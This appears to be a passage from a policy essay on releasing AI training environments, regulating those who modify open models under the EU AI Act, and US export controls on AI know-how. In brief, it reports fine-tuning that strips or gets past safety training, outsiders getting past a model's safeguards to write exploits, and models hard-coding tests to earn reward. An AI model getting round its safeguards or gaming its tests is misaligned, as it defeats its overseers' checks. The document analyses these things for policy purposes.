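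It is hard to find an open developer that has withheld environments and cited safety as the reason. The clearest cases of caution involve weights. OpenAI cited misuse when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, and Z.ai cited dual-use risks when it staged the release of GLM-5.3. Withholding environments on safety grounds is therefore mostly a proposal, and the releases in the table are poor evidence that any developer has adopted it.

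A developer's other choices can help reveal its motive. A developer worried about attackers would publish the tests for a calendar bug but withhold hacking tasks, though it would let a hospital's security team use them. In contrast, a developer protecting its lead would withhold whatever was expensive to build, including the calendar tests, and might sell access to any customer who paid enough.

Commercial secrecy can still keep dangerous material from attackers, but only while the company has a business reason for it. A company that decides to publish its environments to attract developers will have no process for holding back the dangerous ones unless it has thought about safety separately.

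### What the weights alone still allow

The most direct problem with partial release is that the weights already contain the results of training. DeepSeek reports that in an internal evaluation of agent work, the strongest mode of V4-Pro outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, and came close to Opus 4.5. Anyone who downloads the weights gets that ability without the environments used to train it. Withholding the environments can only make it harder to improve that ability further.

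Withholding environments, reward code and data may not make it much harder for others to train a released model further, as Salesforce's bug-repair training of gpt-oss-20b suggests. Much larger models can also be trained further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is about further training all the parameters of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous a determined person could make it by modifying it.

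Open weights also let outsiders generate transcripts of the model attempting tasks, keep the successful ones and train another model to imitate them. DeepSeek's experience suggests that this works well. Models it trained on data from its V3.2 specialists performed only marginally worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. DeepSeek's specialists all started from the same base model, which may have helped, and an outsider training an unrelated or smaller model might do less well. Even so, if a developer publishes the weights but withholds its transcripts, recipients can largely regenerate them.

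Imitation mostly passes on what the first model can already do. To go further, a group needs tasks that the model sometimes fails and a score that separates success from failure. The withheld environments, reward code and data would help a group that can't get such material elsewhere.

For general agent work, others can usually replace the withheld environments and data. NVIDIA and Prime Intellect give environments away, and developers increasingly generate tasks automatically. The Tongyi team says its data pipeline needs no human annotation. A university group built QUEST with entirely synthetic tasks, and its largest model had the best overall results on eight benchmarks among recent open-weight research agents. Research on building environments is also growing quickly. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites more than 500 works.

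Good break-in tasks may be harder to obtain than tasks for research agents and bug repair, which have attracted many public projects because companies and universities want them. Reliable scoring is also hard to build, and a team without security experts may not notice that its model is cheating. Withholding these materials probably helps most where few people publish equivalents and scoring takes specialist knowledge.

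The delay that withholding buys has a simple upper limit:

delay ≤ min(B, P)

Here B is the time an attacker would need to build a substitute, and P is the time until someone else publishes one. For environments like the calendar bug, P is already zero. Suppose a group would need ten months to build a useful collection of break-in tasks, but someone else publishes an equivalent after four. Withholding the original then delays the group by at most four months. With GPT-2, P was less than nine months, even though OpenAI was the leading developer of such models at the time.

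B may be much shorter for a group that needs only a small part of the collection than for one that wants all of it. But P could be very long if every developer who builds a dangerous collection withholds it, so the proposal works much better as a shared norm than as one company's policy.

### What researchers lose

Outsiders who lack the reward code can't trace a habit such as hard-coding to the tests that rewarded it. Without the environments, they also can't tell how much of an improvement came from the algorithm and how much from the tasks. DeepSeek attributes substantial gains in generalisation to its generated environments, but to confirm this, a university group would have to build its own environments and couldn't be sure they were comparable. Inflated benchmark scores are also harder to spot, because researchers with only the weights can't compare the training environments with the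 benchmark.

These harms fall mostly on people with little money, since university groups often can't build their own environments as large laboratories can. Solaiman and colleagues similarly thought that private sharing of models should not excessively harm researchers with limited computing resources. Restrictions can also push work elsewhere. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye warn that scientists may avoid US funding if they fear that the government will block publication. They note that Fouchier's team stated in a later paper that the US National Institutes of Health had not paid for the work.

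Researchers lose much less if developers withhold only break-in tasks and similar material. They could still use the calendar bug to study hard-coding, but they could not check claims about dangerous skills, which most need independent checking. Most serious versions of the proposal therefore include some form of restricted access.

### Graded release

Delay is the simplest compromise. A developer publishes the weights now and the environments later. The delay needs a purpose, such as giving vendors time to patch the programs in the collection. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. It also gives an example of how a leak can cut a delay short. Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, at first offered only hosted access, and the weights leaked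 12 days later.

Vetted access serves researchers sooner. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-2 allowed partners to use the model only for approved research and forbade them to share it. Partners reported every four weeks and submitted papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse consent to publication only on safety grounds. A similar agreement could cover reward code, although Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that adding partners raises the chance of a leak.

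A developer that chooses its own reviewers may drop the critical ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors needn't fear losing access after an unflattering finding. Such a board could also do the job that no agency wanted in the H5N1 dispute, if someone funded it and developers in several countries accepted its decisions.

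OpenAI offered some partners an interface to GPT-2 instead of a copy, and developers could do something similar with environments. A researcher would submit a model's attempts to a server, which would run the hidden tests and return the scores. Anyone with enough scores can train on them, so the owner would have to limit how many each researcher received. With Prime Intellect's settings for INTELLECT-3, 256 tasks and 16 attempts at each, one round of training uses 4,096 scores. A quota of a few thousand would be enough for many audits but would allow little training. Researchers could combine their quotas, so the owner would still need to know who they were.

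Withholding only the hazardous domains would preserve the most openness, but someone has to decide what counts as hazardous. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that people can sometimes use defensive knowledge to attack. An attacker could exploit a collection of security bugs meant for a model to repair, even if its tests reward only repairs. A developer might reasonably publish the calendar bug, withhold tasks that reward a successful break-in, and send everything in between to a reviewer.

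A US policy of March 2012 used lists to screen biology research. Federal agencies gave extra scrutiny to proposals that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and could produce any of seven effects, such as making a disease more transmissible. Lists of this kind don't have to flag much ordinary research. Holtcamp describes two surveys of biomedical research. In one, an initial screening flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress summaries as having potential for misuse. In the other, reviewers applied a stricter standard and flagged 1.6% of 734 project registrations. After a closer look, they judged that nobody could readily use any of the results to harm the public. No comparable count exists for training environments, and a list of hazardous tasks might need frequent revision as models improve.

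The 2012 policy also moved the decision to the start of a project, because a finished manuscript is very hard to contain. Environments are hard to contain too, since contractors, colleagues and cloud providers may all have handled them before anyone considers publication. A funder could ask a university group to settle its release plan before building any break-in tasks. A company that pays for its own work would face no such check. The American rules for biology have the same gap, and Epstein notes that even the 2024 version covers only government-funded research.

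## The case for legal duties on those who modify models

Withholding break-in tasks doesn't stop other people from changing a released model. Suppose a developer has taught its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. Someone else can undo that training, or make the model much better at breaking into software, and the original developer may never find out. Supporters of modifier duties want the law to place some responsibility on the person who makes the change, because that person chose it and is often in the best position to test the result.

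*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how lawmakers in the EU and the UK might regulate downstream developers, which it defines as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model that someone else built. This includes people who don't change the weights but write scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools.

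### How modifiers can defeat rules on original developers

Williams and colleagues think it sensible for regulators to start with original developers, who generally have the money and staff to reduce risks. But a law that requires an original developer to install safeguards achieves little if a modifier can remove them.

Several experiments suggest that people who modify a model can remove or weaken its safeguards. Researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, while largely preserving its abilities. Another team used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and got past OpenAI's checks on training data and outputs. A further study found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safeguards even when the modifier doesn't intend it.

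A modifier can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others, who measured improvements by "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques they studied gave more than a fivefold gain on benchmarks, and many gave more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The techniques ranged from better prompts to tool use, and a gain on a benchmark may not carry over to real work. Even so, the figures show a problem for any law that uses compute to decide which modifications count, because a modification that takes little compute can have a large effect.

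In March 2025, Williams and colleagues described verifiable cases of harm from modified models as "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that injuries are hard to trace to a particular modification, and that journalists tend to report the misuse of a product without asking whether someone had altered its model. Their most plausible examples are deepfakes, including non-consensual sexual images, some of which were probably made with modified image models. The case for placing legal duties on modifiers therefore rests mainly on experiments that show what modifiers could do.

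### Three policies and their costs

Lawmakers could directly regulate those who modify models, require the original developers to limit the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets injured people sue.

Regulating modifiers directly lets a regulator act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. It also makes the legal obligations clear to well-meaning modifiers. These duties could range from light ones, such as registering or updating the original developer's documentation, to demanding ones, such as testing the modified model for dangerous abilities or keeping certain data on chemical and biological weapons out of fine-tuning.

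The main drawback of direct regulation is the number of people it could cover. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from just over 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. A regulator would struggle to monitor so many modifiers, and compliance costs would burden small firms most. Some modifiers also couldn't comply. For example, a company that fine-tunes a closed model through an online service may not know enough about the model to notice that the fine-tuning has weakened a safeguard.

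Duties on original developers keep the number of regulated companies small. A developer might have to vet customers before letting them fine-tune, watch for prohibited training data, cap the compute a customer can use, or leave a safety margin in its risk assessment for likely modifications. Several developers of closed models already do some of this. But Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures would be impractical for open models, where the developer has no accounts to suspend or fine-tuning service to monitor. A cautious developer might also ban modification altogether, which would strengthen its hold over customers, while a less scrupulous one could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do.

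Guidance and tort law require the least new regulation. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and modifiers who hurt nobody pay no damages. But an injured person would have to prove that a modifier was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, usually with little information about how the model worked. Courts also tend to develop tort law slowly. Damages, like punishment, come too late after a catastrophic attack.

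Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now. When governments regulate original developers, they should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Regulators should meanwhile investigate harms to find out whether modified models caused them, and regulate modifiers directly only if serious risks remain.

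They also sketch a form of direct regulation. It would cover a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had some other reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include an explicit warning from the original developer, much greater ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute. Anyone covered would register with the authorities and show either that the change hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards had dealt with it.

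A bank that trained an open model on its own past bugs would probably fall outside this scheme if the original model was unregulated. If the model was regulated, the bank would have to decide whether better bug-finding counts as a much greater ability in a high-risk field, and it might well conclude that it does. Williams and colleagues accept that their scheme leaves such judgements to modifiers, and they consider this flexibility necessary because modification techniques vary widely and change quickly.

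### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU has already adopted a narrow form of direct regulation. The AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into another, but doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission gave its interpretation in its July 2025 guidelines. These aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

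Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission borrowed the idea from EU product rules, under which a substantially overhauled product may count as new. Officials will judge case by case what counts as significant, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

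To make the test easier to apply, the Commission uses compute as an indicator. A modifier will generally count as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The line is relative because a modification with a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. With the rule of thumb for training compute, the model's size cancels out:

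C(modification) / C(original) = 6 × N × D(modification) / (6 × N × D(original)) = D(modification) / D(original)

In ordinary fine-tuning, the modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used. If the developer used 3 trillion tokens, the modifier would need more than 1 trillion. Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token, so the ratio is different.

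If a modifier can't be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission treats 10²³ as the usual minimum for a general-purpose model.

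These fallback lines are normally the lowest that the real line could be, so modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute face a stricter test. If an ordinary model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the real line is 2 × 10²⁴, 60 times the fallback. A modifier who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can avoid the stricter test by estimating the original compute, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

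| Original model | Line if the original compute is known or can be estimated | Line if it is not | Duties of a modifier who becomes a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | One third of the original compute | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | Document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary covering the new training data, and appoint an EU representative if based outside the EU |
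| General-purpose, with systemic risk | One third of the original compute | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | All of the above, and also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |

The documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. A company that fine-tunes an open model on bug reports wouldn't have to explain how the original developer gathered its pretraining data. If the fine-tuned model didn't present systemic risk and the company released it under a qualifying open-source licence, the company could also skip the documentation and the EU representative, but it would still need the copyright policy and the summary.

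The Commission doesn't limit the systemic-risk duties in the same way. If someone becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new version also has the most advanced capabilities. It reasons that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

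A different rule applies when original developers fine-tune their own models. The Commission regards a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run, and it treats any later development by the provider as part of the same model, however much compute it uses. If Z.ai had trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base as Prime Intellect did to make INTELLECT-3, Z.ai would have been developing its existing model further, whereas Prime Intellect has to determine whether it made a new one. The rule also covers work done by others on the provider's behalf, which makes it harder for a company to avoid its duties by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning.

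The one-third line leaves gaps. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and an outside team adds 2 × 10²⁴. The Commission counts the compute used to train inherited weights, so the total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, exceeds the threshold. But the team's addition equals only about 22% of the original compute, so the team probably wouldn't count as a provider and would have no duty to report that the model had crossed the threshold.

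It is unclear how readily the Commission would treat modifiers below the compute threshold as providers. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, which leaves room to treat someone as a provider after a small but dangerous modification. The Commission's FAQ is more reassuring to modifiers, saying that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that used little compute to train a model to break into software, and then sold it, could therefore be a provider on the stricter reading but not on the FAQ's, even if the training had completely changed the model's hacking ability.

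The July 2025 test still seems to apply. The Commission's website carried that version in May 2026, and the law firm CMS applied the same test in its *General-purpose AI models* in June. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the original. This may be a mistake, but it leaves some doubt about whether the Commission has issued a revision.

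### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to reduce risks or recall the model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

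The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

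Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's requests, and noted that a request doesn't imply a breach. The Commission hasn't published the names, so outsiders can't tell whether it has questioned anyone as a modifier. The requests show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, but they are weak evidence that the modifier rule works. The Commission expected few modifiers to meet the one-third criterion when it wrote the guidelines, and described the rule as primarily forward-looking.

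### California and New York

American states have focused less on outside modifiers. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to agent training. But the law covers a developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself. On the most natural reading, someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model with a small fraction of that amount isn't covered, because the original developer's compute doesn't count toward their total. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

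New York's legislature took a different approach in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, so small teams were still exempt. The state later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

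A company that spent 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP modifying a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown would therefore exceed the EU's fallback threshold but reach only 4% of California's. The EU rule can apply to outside modifiers who use far less compute than the original developer, while California's law mostly covers companies that build frontier models themselves.

### The burden on legitimate modifiers

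Most modifiers do ordinary work, such as adapting a model to medical records or a bank's software. Critics of modifier duties fear that legal costs would push small firms out of this work and leave it to the large companies that built the models. Systemic-risk duties would be especially hard on a small team. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

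The Commission can reply that its rule spares almost all of these firms, but it does so by using compute, which measures the size of a modification better than its danger. If fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% of the original training compute, most of it will stay far below the one-third threshold, whether it teaches a model to summarise medical notes or to attack hospitals. Lowering the threshold to 1% would cover many more harmless firms and still miss people who remove safeguards with very little compute.

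Williams and colleagues' scheme does better here because its criteria include whether the modifier knowingly altered safeguards. They would also count heavy compute use as one warning sign among several, and suggest starting at 10% of the threshold for regulating original developers. Under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the fallback line for systemic-risk models. A modifier who used that much could still avoid further duties by showing that the change hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level.

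Another way to limit the burden is to regulate what a modified product is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that, under a separate part of the Act, someone who modifies an AI system in a way that makes it high-risk, such as by turning it into recruitment software, may become its provider. A provider's duties don't depend on the compute used, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for recruitment and similar uses. The EU has also banned the sale of AI systems whose purpose is to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply. This comes close to the targeted action on sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues wanted. This approach works because the purpose of such a product is usually obvious, but it would be harder to apply to a model that finds security flaws, whose purpose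 is less clear.

### Anonymous and foreign modifiers

A regulator can't fine someone who uploads a modified model under a false name if it can't identify them. The criminal group in the earlier examples could train a hacking agent on its own machines without uploading it or telling anyone it existed. The Commission treats some internal use of a model, including use that affects the rights of people in the EU, as placing it on the market, but criminals are unlikely to file technical documentation.

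Supporters of modifier duties can answer that the duties can be useful even if they don't stop determined criminals. A start-up that accidentally removes a safeguard would have a reason to test its model before selling it, and a company that buys the model would know whom to hold responsible. Businesses that build on other people's models can also complain to the AI Office about providers. This is a good reply for accidents and negligence, which a modifier with a reputation and paying customers has good reason to avoid, but it doesn't help much with deliberate attacks.

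Regulators could try to reach anonymous modifiers through the websites that host their models. A website could verify the identity of anyone who uploads a modified version of a powerful model, or remove versions that a regulator has found dangerous. But the Commission's guidelines don't treat the host as the provider, and Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosts for further research. Removing a model from a website also leaves downloaded copies in place. Identity checks would deter some people with good reasons for anonymity, such as researchers who expose faults in a powerful company's model.

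Foreign modifiers are easier to regulate if they want European customers. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the August requests suggest that the Commission intends to apply it to Chinese companies too. An original developer can stay outside the rules by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. If another company then builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider, even if it never changed the weights.

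This gives the EU influence over companies that value its market, but little over a team abroad with no customers or assets in the EU. Such a team could post modified weights on a foreign website, and people in Europe could still download them.

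## The case for export control, and what United States law leaves out

A foreign team beyond the reach of European law can download open weights, but it may not know how to turn them into a good agent. Supporters of export control want governments to act before such teams learn how, by requiring a license from anyone who passes advanced training know-how to a rival country. But American law exempts nearly everything researchers publish, and the AI controls introduced since January 2025 have dealt with weights, access to models and access to chips, not training methods.

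### Why a government might control a recipe

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier models need, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Know-how can partly make up for a shortage of chips, which is the strategic argument for controlling its export too. If an unpublished recipe improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, giving it to a laboratory with 10,000 chips would be roughly like giving that laboratory another 40,000. On benchmarks, most of the techniques Williams and colleagues discuss produced gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

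The size of the American lead also matters. According to the National Law Review, US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July they judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. A recipe that saves a rival three months of trial and error would halve a six-month lead. Opponents can reply that Chinese laboratories came this close while American companies kept their best recipes secret, so the recipes may matter less than advocates think. The figures can't settle the question because they don't show how much the Chinese developers learned from American papers, former employees or models.

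American officials have already treated training methods as sensitive in at least one place. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued new rules on chips and model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* called them necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required data centers that wanted a special authorisation to import chips to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" to the same high standard as advanced model weights. This was a duty to prevent theft and did not require anyone to get a license to share a technique, but it shows that officials thought unpublished methods were worth stealing.

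Export control also has an advantage over a general ban on publication. American companies could keep using the know-how at home, and officials could approve transfers to allies while refusing them to rivals.

Export controls could help only with methods that American laboratories have discovered but not published, and that laboratories elsewhere would not soon rediscover. This excludes methods that foreign laboratories already have, such as DeepSeek's way of generating environments.

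### How the American rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology, many of which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter must first determine whether an item is subject to the regulations. If it is, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and then considers the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Many items subject to the regulations don't need a license for most destinations.

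The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), explains that the statute defines "technology" as information, whether or not in physical form, that is "necessary for the development, production or use" of something else, such as a product or a piece of software. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". The recipe for training a bug-repair agent, meaning the settings and order of stages, is information that a developer may well need to build the agent. But because the definition ties technology to another item, officials who wanted to control a recipe would have to identify what it is required for.

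An export can take place entirely inside the United States. SEMI (2026), a semiconductor trade association, defines a deemed export as the disclosure of controlled technology or source code there to a foreign national, someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The disclosure can happen in a phone call, webinar, training session or facility tour, or when a company gives someone access to a computer. If BIS controlled a training recipe, an engineer in San Francisco might need a license before explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

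Two exclusions keep most academic work outside this system. The first covers published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* (2026) in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by placing it in a public library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers in any country, intending it to become public if accepted.

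The second exclusion, for fundamental research, is in section 734.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish and haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university group can therefore share results with foreign students before it has written a paper.

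### Three transfers

Suppose an American researcher posts a recipe for training bug-repair agents on arXiv, a public website for research papers. Anyone can read it and pass it on, so it counts as published, and she can explain its contents to people in other countries without an EAR license. She also didn't need a license to send a draft to a co-author in Beijing, because she intended to publish it.

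Posting the recipe doesn't require a license. Under an official set of questions and answers in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a scientist can send a foreign journal a paper on a subject that normally needs a license without one, because the regulations don't cover technology that "is made public by the transaction in question". That supplement may no longer be in force, but the current text treats manuscripts the same way. An author can therefore take controlled technology outside the regulations by publishing it, provided that no employer or sponsor restricts publication.

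The exclusion applies only to what the author makes public. The environments that NVIDIA published with Nemotron 3 Super are outside the EAR, but any that it keeps private in the United States are subject to it, even though the paper mentions that they exist.

In the second case, a company pays a university group to build training environments, and the contract lets the company veto any paper. The rules allow a sponsor to review a draft so that the researchers don't accidentally reveal proprietary information it gave them, and they allow a short delay to protect patent rights. Under a general veto, however, the researchers are no longer free to publish. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns that the exclusion doesn't apply if a university gives a sponsor the right to approve publications, or if a professor signs a private confidentiality agreement that restricts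 the findings.

The group's environments are then subject to the EAR. If BIS controls such environments, the university may need licenses before it lets some foreign students work on them. The group can regain the exclusion if the company gives up its veto or the restriction expires. Even without a veto, the exclusion doesn't cover an unpublished training framework that the company lends to the group, because that framework didn't arise from the group's research.

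In the third case, an American laboratory emails a colleague at its office abroad a recipe that it has not published and does not plan to publish. Neither exclusion applies, so the email is an export. Whether it needs a license depends on the control list and on who receives the recipe. If no entry on the list covers the recipe, the laboratory can usually send it without a license unless the destination, the recipient or the intended use triggers a separate restriction.

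### ECCN 4E091 and the missing entry for methods

The entry ECCN 4E091 came closest to covering training know-how. BIS created it in January 2025 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. A legal summary on Mondaq (2025) explains that a model had to reach 10²⁶ operations of training compute to qualify, including any later fine-tuning. BIS believed that no existing model had reached that threshold, but expected some to soon. The entry didn't necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code.

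Exporting controlled weights would have required a license for every destination, although companies from a short list of allied countries could have used an exception. BIS would normally have refused applications for other countries. The rule also covered fine-tuned versions of controlled weights, and weights trained abroad if the data center used certain American-controlled chips or equipment. Permanent employees of companies based in the listed allied countries would not have needed deemed-export licenses.

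Three exemptions protected open models and many closed ones:

- BIS didn't control published weights, whatever compute had gone into them. Whether a particular open model counted as published depended on its licence, since a licence that forbids redistribution restricts further dissemination.
- It didn't control a closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful published model. If anyone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have escaped control.
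- It didn't control a closed model that a company had built on published weights with only a limited amount of further training.

The limit on further training was 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training compute, whichever was higher:

allowance = max(10²⁵, 0.1 × C)

Here C is the training compute. A company could have added about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ and kept its closed version outside the entry. A full-length round of agent training with Prime Intellect's settings for INTELLECT-3 takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so even the minimum allowance would have covered more than 380,000 rounds. If a recipe had made a model much better at hacking within that allowance, the new weights still would not have been subject to export control.

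The framework's guidelines for authorised data centers also exempted the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so the duty to guard proprietary techniques didn't require a company to keep them secret.

BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days from publication, until mid-May 2025, to comply with most of the changes. That month the new administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. But the National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that BIS had announced this in a press release and never amended the regulations, so 4E091 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for more than a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

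BIS finally rescinded the framework in an interim final rule, published in the Federal Register and effective on 19 November 2026. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists it as document 2026-23529. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule removed 4E091, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that it also removed the related rule on foreign-trained weights. The United States therefore no longer has a control list entry for the weights of advanced models.

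Removing 4E091 changed little for training methods, because the entry had covered only model weights. Neither law firm describes a remaining entry for training recipes, environments or reward code. The AI entries they discuss cover advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. A laboratory would still need to check the whole list before sending a recipe abroad, because a document about training can also contain controlled technology for chips or servers.

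### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

BIS can require a company to get a license for particular transactions by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without publishing a list entry. In April 2025 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and the only public record was a filing Nvidia made to its investors.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter of this kind to Anthropic about two new model families, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown, the company would need a license before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Public reports linked the letter to another American company's warning that researchers had got past the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said it couldn't identify and block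 only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The National Law Review reported that access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Later that month, it reported that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions.

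The first letter cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

Mayer Brown questions how far either ground extends. In its letter, BIS treated a model itself as controlled technology for the first time, but didn't identify what the model was necessary to develop, produce or use. It also treated remote access as an export, although it had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet wasn't an export if the customer received no technology or source code. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis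 for concern about foreign intelligence services, but objects that the license requirement covered every foreign person, whereas the military-intelligence rules name particular countries, including China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the directive set aside.

The letters matter for training know-how mainly as a precedent. If the department can treat a model as technology, it could make a stronger case for treating a recipe the same way, because a recipe is plainly information and a developer needs it to produce the model. The department could send a letter to one laboratory without waiting for a new list entry. The letter could not easily cover a recipe that the laboratory had already published, since the regulation on military-intelligence users applies only to items subject to the EAR.

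A license requirement that included foreign employees could shut some of them out of almost all their work, because engineers training an agent have to discuss the settings, read the reward code and watch the run. Anthropic could switch off customers' access to a model while it negotiated, but a laboratory can't train an agent without giving its engineers this information. Officials exempted Anthropic's own staff, which suggests that they recognised the problem, but the exemption took two weeks.

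A public entry would be easier for companies to follow. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could set technical criteria in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know which models worry the government. BIS could do the same for methods, for example by listing unpublished environments that reward successful break-ins. Companies could then comment on the definition and train staff before a dispute arose. But a detailed entry would show rivals what American officials consider valuable, which is the attention hazard Bostrom described.

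### Controlling chips instead

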